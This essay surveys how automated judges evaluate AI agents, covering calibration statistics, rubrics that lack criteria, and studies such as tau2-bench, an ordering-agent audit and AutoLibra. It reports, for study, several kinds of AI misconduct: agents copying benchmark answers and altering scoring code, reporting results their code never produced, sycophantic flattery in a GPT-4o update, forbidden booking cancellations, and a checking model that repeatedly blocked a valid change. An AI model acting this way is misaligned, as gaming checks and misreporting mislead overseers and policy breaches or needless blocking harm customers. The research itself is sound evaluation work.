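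Even the better result shows that a weak judge contributes little. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan-Gladen correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. None of the seven judges they tested on votes of this kind was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat direct evaluation with the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, a small judge model was accurate enough.

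A company may want to show only that its agent's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test estimates how often the judge would flag transcripts if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty about both the new transcripts and the judge's error rates. The company can certify the agent if the judge flags the new transcripts at a lower rate than this threshold. The test limits the probability of certifying an unsafe agent to a chosen level, such as 5%, plus an approximation error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be less precise when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small.

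Suppose the shop uses its 1,000 labelled transcripts for calibration, and the judge flags 7.2% of 10,000 new ones. The developers want to certify that fewer than 8% of the new transcripts contain a failure. At a true rate of 8%, the judge would flag about 9.0%, and the margin lowers the threshold to about 8.0%. The agent passes because 7.2% is below that threshold, even though 10% of the new transcripts contain a failure if they resemble the old ones.

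The test has worked correctly, because it certifies only the rate of failures as people labelled them. All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Chen and colleagues define their target as the average human label, Lee and colleagues assume that people either don't disagree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and Feng and colleagues say they certify models "relative to the provided calibration data". A company can therefore get a narrow confidence interval for a narrower question than the one it cares about.

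The calibration transcripts must also be chosen properly, and there must be enough of them. Chen and colleagues assume that developers choose them at random from the full set, so developers can't label only the ones that look suspicious. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to a comparison with 48 calibration items on each side. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so it couldn't show which side was better.

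### Comparing the judge with overall grades

Comparing the judge's grades with people's can reveal a missing criterion if the people give overall grades, as in the EvalGen study, because they can then fail a transcript for the overcharge even though no criterion covers it.

If the graders notice every failure, the same 72 flags produce quite different results:

| | Labels on the named criterion | Overall grades |
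|---|---|---|
| **Raw agreement** | 97.6% | 93.6% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| **Share of labelled failures flagged** | 90% | 54% |
| **Rogan-Gladen estimate** | 6% | 10% |

Raw agreement falls by only four points, so a team that looked only at agreement might not notice a problem. The drop in recall is much clearer, from 0.90 to 0.54. With the lower figure as its sensitivity, the correction now gives the right rate for all failures. The agent also no longer passes the certification test, because the judge flagged 7.2% of transcripts and would flag only about 6.2% at a failure rate of 8%.

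Overall grades alone don't show which criterion is missing. To find it, the developers would have to read the 46 transcripts that people failed and the judge passed, which contain six wrong dates and 40 overcharges. They don't need to grade all 1,000 transcripts to notice the problem, because a random sample of 50 has about an 87% chance of including at least one overcharge. For a failure that occurs in 1% of transcripts, the chance is about 39%.

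Grades for each criterion are still useful alongside overall grades, because a team with both can estimate the second and third factors separately.

However, a correction based on overall grades can quickly go out of date. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate remains valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates for good and bad outputs stay the same, while prediction-powered inference does not. Here, a change in the mix of failures would break that condition, because the judge's sensitivity of 0.54 is an average of 90% for wrong dates and 0% for overcharges.

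Suppose an update to the agent reduces wrong dates to 20 per 1,000 transcripts but increases overcharges to 80. The total is still 100 failures. The judge now catches 18 of them and still raises 18 false alarms, for an apparent failure rate of 3.6%. Correcting that rate with the old sensitivity and specificity gives 3.1%. The developers would think failures had fallen by more than two thirds.

Judges' error rates can also differ between the models they evaluate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but when the two models shared one calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma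 than for Qwen. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a judge that barely beats chance, so small calibration errors can produce very large errors in the corrected accuracy. Fiedler recommends measuring that quantity separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or varies between models.

### Failures that graders don't notice

Overall grades can expose a missing criterion only if the graders notice the failure. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer service conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Software determined success mainly by checking the final state of the database. The raters were satisfied with 40 conversations, but the agent had failed in 23 of them (57.5%), compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. The first figure is uncertain because it comes from only 40 conversations,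 but the raters' satisfaction was apparently almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded.

Two language models predicted the panel's satisfaction about as well as the human raters predicted one another's. A team that validated its judge this way would find high agreement but learn little about whether customers got what they asked for. Of the conversations with deliberately weakened agents, the human raters gave the highest rating to one that broke off before the agent had finished.

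These raters scored satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, whereas a developer would check whether the order was correct. Bodhwani and colleagues also used a judge that saw the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored whether the agent had resolved the task and followed company policy. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed, but only 20.0% of those this judge accepted were failures. Of those accepted by a judge that rated satisfaction without seeing the goal or the tool calls, 32.7% were failures. The judges differed in both instructions and evidence, so the comparison can't show which mattered more, but people giving overall grades probably also need to be told to check the outcome and given the evidence to do so.

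Some failures don't show in the part of a run that graders usually read. Someone who read only the replies in Mohammadi's support desk could not have known that the agent had skipped an eligibility check. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, found that an agent may report a result its code doesn't produce or describe a method it never ran. Readers can't detect these failures from the final report alone, so the experts also examined the code, logs and data files.

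People can also be misled by how an answer sounds, even when they have all the evidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies. It also found that annotators preferred more assertive answers and that assertiveness affected how well they spotted errors. A grader without medical or legal training may have to judge answers in those fields mostly by their tone.

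Even careful readers miss things. Two annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One flagged 15 and the other flagged nine, with eight in common.

When the graders and the judge miss the same failures, the judge looks more accurate than it is. Suppose the shop's graders notice only 20 of the 40 overcharges. They would fail 80 transcripts, and the judge's 54 correct flags would give it a recall of 67.5% instead of 54%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would fall from 10% to 8%. If the graders noticed none of the overcharges, their overall grades would match the labels on the named criterion, and the judge would appear to catch 90% of all failures.

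## Tests that count what judges missed

To measure how many failures a judge misses, someone has to look for failures without relying on the judge's criteria, then check which ones the judge flagged. The resulting counts can look alarming, but a missing criterion is only one reason a failure might not be reflected in the score.

### Thirty failure patterns in an ordering agent

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat for brands in Southeast Asia. In their tests it served a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers product questions and applies dietary restrictions, and it should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A program generated the conversations by combining a scenario, such as a cancellation or a large group order, with a language, a type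 of customer and a length of five to nine customer turns.

After each conversation, an automated judge gave a pass or fail on three criteria: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether the conversation passed overall.

Reviewers read the full conversations, including the tool calls. They recorded a failure pattern only if the same behaviour recurred across several conversations, scenarios or languages. In the largest batch, a second reviewer, told to refute each finding, confirmed 85 of 147 suspected faults and rejected 22. The three batches produced 30 patterns.

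| Kind of failure | Patterns | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Losing track of the cart, quantities or what the customer means** | 8 | none |
| **Wrong knowledge or misused tools** | 8 | partly, under intent |
| **Brand voice** | 7 | brand voice |
| **Broken guardrails, such as ordering without confirmation** | 3 | none |
| **Poor recovery, such as staying stuck after a cancelled request for help** | 2 | none |
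| **Safety, such as allergens** | 2 | none |

Half of the patterns had no matching criterion. In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy they just remembered, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. The judge had no criterion for this and recorded the problem under brand voice.

In the first batch, the automatic checks caught two of nine patterns, or 22%. With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. In the second batch, the release gate caught none of 23 confirmed defects. Zhang and colleagues put the share caught across all batches at about 18%, which they treat as a rough guide because the batches counted different things.

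They attribute both results to the release gate, but the two catches in the first batch probably came from a separate log, in which the system records failures on the three criteria. Their records show that the gate failed no conversation in the second batch, which covers conversations 166 to 265 and so includes all of the first batch, 166 to 196.

### What the judge noticed and the gate ignored

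The release gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a rule written in code. It doesn't use the judge's scores, so all 23 defects would have passed even with a perfect judge and a complete rubric. This result is therefore evidence of a fault in the gate's setup, not evidence about the criteria.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the order's state or confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, but only because the agent had returned no reply. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge noted a problem.

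The misfiled notes are the study's evidence of a missing criterion. The judge had no category for an order that went through without confirmation, so it used the loosest one available. It could still notice the problem and describe it in a note, but a developer who looked only at the scores would have tried to improve the agent's tone of voice. The missing categories affected the second of the four steps from a failure to a score, and the unconnected gate broke the fourth.

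The figure of 113 out of 114 makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The judge filed 121 of the 125 notes under brand voice, including both notes about knowledge and tools, which fit at least partly under intent. It may have put almost everything there whatever criteria the rubric contained.

Nobody checked whether the notes were correct, either. Without seeing the judge's output, the two annotators read 80 of the agent's conversations and found defects in 19% and 11% of them. The judge noted a suspected bug in 57% of the 220 conversations it graded. The two samples may differ, and people overlook defects, but many of the notes could be false alarms. A gate that failed every conversation with a note would have blocked more than half of the 220.

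Zhang and colleagues also argue that the judge catches faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, but misses faults that depend on earlier turns. In one of their examples, a customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm "my order". To spot a mistake, a judge has to take into account what the agent proposed three turns earlier. This explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it with ratings such as "medium" and "very low", not counts. It also fits poorly with the notes, since nine in ten of them described problems with the order or its confirmation, the faults the judge supposedly misses.

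The researchers propose adding criteria for order state, guardrails, recovery and safety, and connecting the scores to the gate. They predict that the new criteria would mainly correct the labels, and that catching more faults would require a judge that is shown how the cart changes from turn to turn. They haven't tested either repair. A direct test would be to rejudge a batch of human-labelled conversations with the longer rubric and count how many more faults the judge found.

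The study covers one agent and one brand, and a single analyst reviewed the batch with 23 defects. The generated conversations contain an unusually large share of difficult scenarios in which later turns depend on earlier ones, so the automatic checks might catch a larger share of failures with ordinary customers.

### Staging situations that ordinary runs lack

The ordering agent's scenarios gave it a chance to fail, but in many tests the situation that would expose a failure never arises. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having the judge take part in the test. They used a life-simulation game in which a family of five shares a house and language models can control the characters. Designers wrote 32 criteria for the characters' behaviour, including whether a character who agrees to fetch a coffee does so and how a parent or guardian responds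 to a child's dangerous request.

For each criterion, the judge chooses a family member to play, usually someone who can cause the problem. To test the response to a dangerous request, it would normally play the child. It looks up the characters' relationships and recent events, plans a situation, and acts it out with the same speech and actions available to any other character. It then watches the others over the next turns and either gives a verdict or tries again in a different way. A character who promises to fetch the coffee passes only by fetching it or offering a concrete alternative.

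A judge that takes part can easily give away the answer, so a second call to a model reviews each planned move. In one example, the criterion is how a character called Jiyeon handles a danger to a child called Minjun. The judge may tell Jiyeon that Minjun is reaching for the big knife, but it must not warn Minjun directly, because Jiyeon should do that.

Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two that could use only logs of ordinary sessions. One read the log once, and the other could search it. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and the same rules for reaching a verdict. The characters ran on three kinds of software, ranging from a program that chose at random to an agent with a memory, with three sessions for each.

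| | Judge in the game | Judge reading logs | Judge searching logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence coverage** | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| **Failures found, of 144 that people labelled** | 87 | 12 | 46 |
| **Passes found, of 114 that people labelled** | 93 | 73 | 58 |

For evidence coverage, each judge decided for itself whether it had enough evidence for a verdict. The gap was widest for criteria about conflict, where the judge in the game reached a verdict every time and the log reader only 19% of the time. Family members rarely insult each other or break promises unless someone provokes them.

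The log reader caught only 12 of 144 failures, but its 132 misses include answers of "insufficient evidence", which may often have been right for the log in question. The comparison therefore mainly measures whether the relevant situation occurred. The judge in the game still missed 57 failures, and it matched people only 33% of the time on criteria about memory. The evidence for those criteria is scattered through a long history, and staging one more scene doesn't bring it together.

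Staging is fairly quick. The judge worked through all 32 criteria in about 21 minutes, compared with about an hour for a designer. But staging doesn't supply a missing criterion. The designers had written the criteria in advance, although they added some during development after reading the judge's notes on other behaviour. A judge playing a customer of the kitchenware shop could provoke the toaster error, but with only the shop's two original criteria, it would still pass the run.

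### Forbidden changes to a database

Some benchmarks need no judge because they check what the agent did to a database. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy. The benchmark scores them by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used tau2-bench to test whether a judge would reach the same verdicts from transcripts.

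The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Over 2,160 runs, it agreed with the benchmark 56% of the time. It passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark marked as failures. When the judge scored the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time, so checking only its consistency would not have revealed these errors.

The benchmark can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs by hand. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels suggest that the benchmark wrongly failed about 11% of runs and the judge wrongly passed about 40%, so most of the disagreement came from the judge's errors.

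In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. In one, it cancelled an airline booking that the customer had no right to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The original judge, which was given shortened transcripts and no policy, passed all 11. Im then gave full transcripts to three models, with and without the policy, and compared the models with a simple program that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

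| | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 10 | 1 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini with policy** | 11 | 0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9 | 4 |
| **GPT-4.1 with policy** | 10 | 3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6 | 11 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol with policy** | 0 | 40 |
| **Simple program** | 0 | 2 |
| **Benchmark's own scoring** | 0 | 9 |

The 92.3% figure comes from a small, old model and is a poor guide to what a current judge would miss. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better but still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 79%.

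Giving the models the policy document helped surprisingly little. The two older models passed about as many forbidden changes with it as without it. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 runs that people considered fully correct. A policy is harder to apply than a single clear criterion because it contains many conditions and exceptions. The human labellers had trouble with it too, and their kappa for policy compliance was only 0.31 even after they met to agree on an interpretation.

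The simple program also caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two of the correct runs, but someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change. It doesn't check whether the change was the right one, so it passed all 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. It would pass the toaster run as well, because the customer did want to place an order.

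Im also tested safeguards in which a model checked each change before the agent made it. They didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, and some of them blocked legitimate ones. In one run, the checking model rejected a valid change to an order five times, repeatedly on the grounds that nothing showed the order was still pending. Better criteria wouldn't have fixed this, because the order's status appeared 950 characters into a record and the software had passed on only the first 800.

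### Adding a criterion to the same transcripts

To isolate the effect of a missing criterion, a researcher would change only the criterion and keep the transcripts and judge the same. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) comes close to this in a study of AI agents that analyse biological data. The main test used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, Zhang and Li prepared one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence supported a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

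One question asked for the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, and the expected answer was PECAM1. The researchers swapped PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7 instead. In 11 of 16 runs, the agents still answered PECAM1. The benchmark gave those runs full marks and gave zero to the five that followed the data.

Agents could often answer the questions without the data. Those built on Anthropic's Claude models got 95% right with the data files and 83% without them. When the researchers hid the gene names on ten of the questions, these agents followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could analyse the data, but they seem to have relied on prior knowledge instead when they could see the gene names.

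Zhang and Li then tested whether judges would notice. Each judge received the question, the original answer key and a shortened record of the analysis, but wasn't told that the data had changed. They measured how often a run that followed the reversed data scored higher than one that didn't, counting ties as half. A judge that scored both kinds of run alike would get 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 12% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 10%, so both strongly favoured the runs that ignored the data.

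The researchers then told the judges that matching the reference answer wasn't enough and that an answer must score low if the agent's own analysis didn't support it. On the same runs, the figures rose to 83% for Claude and 73% for GPT. The judges' scores stayed nearly as stable as before when an edit only shuffled or renamed items in the data.

The new instruction helped less when the evidence was missing. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from the data. The agent reported that the gene was absent but gave the expected answer from memory, and Claude lowered the agent's score from 6 to 2 out of 10. For similar runs on another question, the score fell from 7 to 3. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" to the answer form also helped. With the evidence removed, the credit that the Claude agents received for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. Without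 that option, even an agent that noticed the missing evidence had to pick an answer, much as the ordering agent's judge had to pick brand voice.

This is good evidence that naming a criterion can change what a capable judge rewards, but it isn't a clean test of adding a criterion the judges lacked. The judges had an answer key that was wrong for the edited data, so the new instruction also told them not to rely on a misleading reference. They were already rating whether the results supported the answer, and when the evidence disappeared, that rating changed by about twice as much as the overall score (0.49 compared with 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). The judges had partly recognised the problem, but the original prompt gave it too little weight. The researchers also knew which fault they were looking for when they wrote the instruction, and they had no human scores to check the judges against.

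A second study changed the rubric in the opposite direction. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) started with five criteria for customer service agents and removed them one at a time. Without the criterion for fulfilling the customer's request, the share of failed runs that the judge passed rose from 11.5% to 13.5%. Removing a criterion about tools lowered it to 9.6%, and removing any of the other three changed nothing. The test is direct but tiny, since the reported figures fit a set of 62 runs, 52 of them failures, in which each of the two changes came from a single verdict. Even with all five criteria, the judge was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.09.

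A criterion can help only if the judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 of the medical conversations in HealthBench and reversed the meaning of their criteria, so that a pass should become a fail and vice versa. Google's Gemma changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases, and Meta's Llama in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but such faults are unlikely to explain most of the result. A team with a weak judge could add the right criterion and see almost no difference in its scores.

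### What logs contain behind an outcome score

Judges often look bad against a benchmark's own scores, but those scores can also hide mistakes. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of 13 models on the airline tasks of tau-Bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Im used. They began with tasks that almost no agent had passed. Two language models assessed whether the failed runs should have counted as correct, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

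They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since the faulty tasks were half the total, the agents must have averaged about 1.6% on them.

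The logs also showed failures by agents with respectable scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline that compared only their scores would not have known that GPT-4 Turbo was more likely to give refunds to customers who insisted.

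Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from other tests. Some agents found the benchmark's answers online and copied them, and others altered the code that scored them. Some charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that gives up gets the same failing score as one that overcharges a customer.

Language models can search far more logs than people could read, but they also raise false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers had confirmed as faulty, along with 12 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25, along with 9 others. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. A team at Amazon had examined the same 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the researchers on 41.

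The models that search logs also need a rubric. The rubric for finding faulty tasks considered only failed runs, so it couldn't find runs that had wrongly passed. To find out how often agents gave in to customers, the researchers had to think of that question and write another rubric. Log analysis makes the evidence available, but a model reading a log with a narrow question can miss a failure outside that question as easily as a judge with a narrow criterion can.

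### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A missing test can also matter when a company decides whether to release a model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

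A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before the launch. Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Experts talked to the model, and a small group of users tried it in a comparison with the existing version. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

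None of the tests used for the launch decision tracked sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They weren't testing specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. As with the ordering agent, someone noticed a problem and the outcome didn't change, but here people considered the warning before setting it aside.

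The user comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If training on users' approval made the model more sycophantic, a test that measured users' approval was likely to count the sycophancy as an improvement.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' impressions. The case for that last change is weaker than it seems in hindsight, because OpenAI published its account a week after the rollout and didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

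## Finding criteria that nobody wrote down

A team can look for missing criteria by reviewing what its agent has already done or by working out what a good run of the task would require. At the kitchenware shop, a developer might read transcripts until one showed a customer paying for a toaster that was no longer in the basket. Or the developer might list what anyone who takes orders has to get right, with charging the correct amount near the top. Both methods would find this criterion, but each also finds criteria that the other tends to miss.

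### Error analysis

Error analysis is the practice of reading transcripts to find out how a system fails. Two of its best-known advocates are Hamel Husain, a machine learning engineer, and Shreya Shankar, the first author of the EvalGen study, who teach a paid course on it together. In *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (2025), they recommend putting one expert in charge, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert reads about 100 transcripts, passes or fails each one, and comments freely on anything that seems wrong, in enough detail for a new employee to understand.

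The expert then sorts the comments into fewer than ten groups and counts the comments in each. For an assistant that helped people rent apartments, the largest groups were conversations where the assistant was awkward or forgetful, failures to transfer the customer to a person, and mistakes in rescheduling appointments. Each important group becomes a criterion, such as whether the assistant transfers customers who ask for a person. Code checks the criterion if a clear rule can decide it, and otherwise an automated judge does.

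These steps come from qualitative social science, where researchers call writing free comments "open coding" and grouping them "axial coding". In a shorter guide, *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar also borrow the rule that the expert can stop at "theoretical saturation", when further transcripts neither reveal new kinds of failure nor change the existing ones. A revision in September 2026 reduced how much the expert reads. From a set of about 100 transcripts, the expert now comments on at least 30 alone, and an AI agent then searches the rest for similar failures, which the expert accepts or rejects.

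Saturation is weak evidence that a list is complete. A failure that affects 1% of transcripts has a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 30 and a 63% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100. The agent's search for similar failures is little help in finding a kind of failure that nobody has described yet. The guide also suggests that beginners record only the first failure in each transcript, because early mistakes often cause later ones. If the shop's agent gave a wrong delivery date and then overcharged the customer, a beginner would record only the wrong date.

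A criterion based on a single striking failure can also fit that case too closely. Husain and Shankar advised Peter Yang, who writes a newsletter, to run his podcast tool on at least a dozen past interviews and compare the results with his own final edits before turning a failure into a criterion.

People disagree about how much of this work a model can do. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) lets a model propose groups but has people do the first reading. In one of its examples, users complain of "lag" and a model files the complaints under general performance issues, so the team never learns that slow responses are a recurring problem.

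In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models carry out the whole process. Their system, AutoTraceGT, labels what happens in each transcript, groups the labels, and keeps adding batches of transcripts until two in a row produce few new groups. They tested it on three benchmarks, each of which already had a list of failure types that experts had built from about 500 transcripts. AutoTraceGT's lists included between 74% and 91% of the experts' types, along with some that the experts' lists lacked, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never making it.

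A model's first reading can therefore be more useful than hamel.dev's advice implies. But another model decided which types matched, and on one benchmark AutoTraceGT's list covered only 58% of the experts' explanations of individual failures. The system also merges new groups into old ones whenever it can, so it reaches saturation sooner.

### How AutoLibra turns comments into criteria

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) asked people to read a transcript and write one comment on what the agent did well or badly, which took less than five minutes. The system automates the rest in four steps.

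1. GPT-4o splits each comment into separate points and ties each point to something the agent did. One user wrote that an agent had produced a consistent holiday plan but froze in the last few minutes. This gives a positive point about the agent's 20-day itinerary for the Maldives and a negative point about the freeze.
2. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, groups points about similar behaviour, including praise and complaints. The freeze goes with praise for an agent that quickly wrote and ran a program, because both concern responsiveness. Each group becomes a "metric", which is a criterion with a definition and lists of good and bad behaviour.
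3. A judge, also o3-mini, rates every transcript on each criterion as positive, negative or not applicable.
4. GPT-4o compares the judge's verdicts with the points from the comments. A point and a verdict match if they concern the same behaviour and are both positive or both negative.

A standard clustering program failed at the second step because it grouped the points by task instead of behaviour. In the shop, it might have put all the comments about kettles together.

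The final comparison produces two figures:

Feedback coverage = (points with a matching verdict) / (all points)

Redundancy = (verdicts that match no point) / (all positive and negative verdicts)

Suppose the shop has criteria for politeness, answering the question and charging correctly. A reviewer comments on two runs, the toaster run and one in which the agent found a kettle quickly but ignored a question about its warranty. The second run involved no payment, so the criterion about charges doesn't apply to it.

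| Run | Behaviour | Reviewer's point | Judge's verdict | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toaster** | Politeness | good | good | yes |
| **Toaster** | Answering the question | good | good | yes |
| **Toaster** | Charging correctly | bad | good | no |
| **Warranty** | Politeness | none | good | no |
| **Warranty** | Answering the question | bad | bad | yes |
| **Warranty** | Speed | good | no criterion | no |

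Three of the reviewer's five points have a matching verdict, so feedback coverage is 60%. Two of the judge's five verdicts match no point, so redundancy is 40%. Coverage is incomplete because the shop has no criterion for speed and the judge misapplied the criterion about charges.

Feedback coverage differs from failure recall because it counts praise as well as complaints and omits any failure that no reviewer mentions. Here, the criteria capture only one of the reviewer's two complaints.

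"Redundancy" is also a misleading name, because a verdict can count as redundant without duplicating anything. In the warranty run, the verdict that the agent was polite was correct, but it counted as redundant because the reviewer didn't mention politeness. A verdict that identified a real failure every reviewer had overlooked would raise redundancy too.

AutoLibra uses both coverage and redundancy to choose how many criteria to keep. It generates 20 sets of four to 13 criteria each and picks the least redundant set whose feedback coverage is within one percentage point of the highest. It then repeats the search with sets of about the same size. Because redundancy only decides between sets with nearly equal coverage, the preference for less redundancy can't remove a criterion that raises coverage by more than a point, but it can remove one that concerns failures reviewers rarely notice.

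### AutoLibra's results and checks

The best feedback coverage ranged from 60% on Sotopia, where agents act out social situations, to 88% on WebArena and WebVoyager, where they use websites. Zhu and colleagues think the variety of Sotopia's tasks explains its low coverage. Coverage levelled off at six to ten criteria.

Coverage was less than five percentage points lower on comments that the system hadn't used to build the criteria. This is encouraging, but these comments came from only about 20 transcripts for each of those three benchmarks and raised one or two points per transcript. A difference of five percentage points would amount to one or two of the points raised in the comments.

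People checked random samples of 40 results from three of the steps on each of five benchmarks. They considered 95% of the points correctly tied to behaviour, 92% of the judge's verdicts correct, and 90% of the match decisions correct. On WebVoyager, only 83% of the match decisions were right, so the 88% coverage there is a rough estimate. The reviewers were assessing answers a model had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree. Nobody checked the grouping of points directly, because sorting more than 400 of them by hand would have taken too long.

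### Criteria that experts had overlooked

Zhu and colleagues compared AutoLibra's criteria with lists experts had written for three of the benchmarks. On WebVoyager, the experts put 44% of failures into a single category, "navigation stuck". AutoLibra divided it into four criteria, including recovery from errors and dealing with barriers to access. It also found two problems that weren't on the experts' list. Agents searched inefficiently in 7% of the rated runs and wrote poor final summaries in 18%.

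For Sotopia, the new criteria covered negotiating tactics, flexibility in conversation, and whether the agent responded to the other person and ended the conversation properly. But AutoLibra had no separate criteria for five of the seven dimensions that Sotopia's designers proposed. Zhu and colleagues argue that three of these, including financial benefits, overlap with whether the agent achieved its goal. They acknowledge that the other two, relationships and social rules, cover rare behaviour that AutoLibra missed.

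AutoLibra also missed the problems with interpreting images that experts had blamed for 25% of WebVoyager's failures. Its reviewers read the runs as text, so they had no images to comment on.

The new criteria also call for caution because of who wrote the comments. Five of the paper's authors wrote them for every benchmark except CoGym, where they came from users who worked with an agent on tasks such as planning a trip. AutoLibra produced nine criteria on CoGym, and all of them fitted the experts' five existing categories. The new criteria therefore came only from benchmarks where AI researchers had written the comments. Ordinary users might have noticed different things, or fewer.

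### Criteria that appeared as agents improved

As an agent improves, it may reach situations where it can fail in new ways. Zhu and colleagues studied this with *Baba Is AI*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks. They collected comments on 18 runs, derived criteria, improved the agent's prompt, and repeated the process. Over three rounds of improvement, the agent's success rate rose from roughly 30% to 55%, and the number of criteria grew from four to nine.

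The first four criteria concerned basic abilities such as recognising what wins the game. A criterion for coordinating several subtasks appeared only after the second improvement, and one for dealing with immovable obstacles only after the third.

The weaknesses behind the later criteria may have been there from the start. When the judge applied those criteria to the original agent, only 2.5% of its verdicts on coordinating subtasks were positive. The original agent was already failing at this, but it moved around almost at random, so reviewers had more obvious problems to write about. Each round also brought new runs and new comments. No group of reviewers kept commenting on the unchanged agent, so nobody can tell how many of the new criteria came from the improvements and how many from reading more runs.

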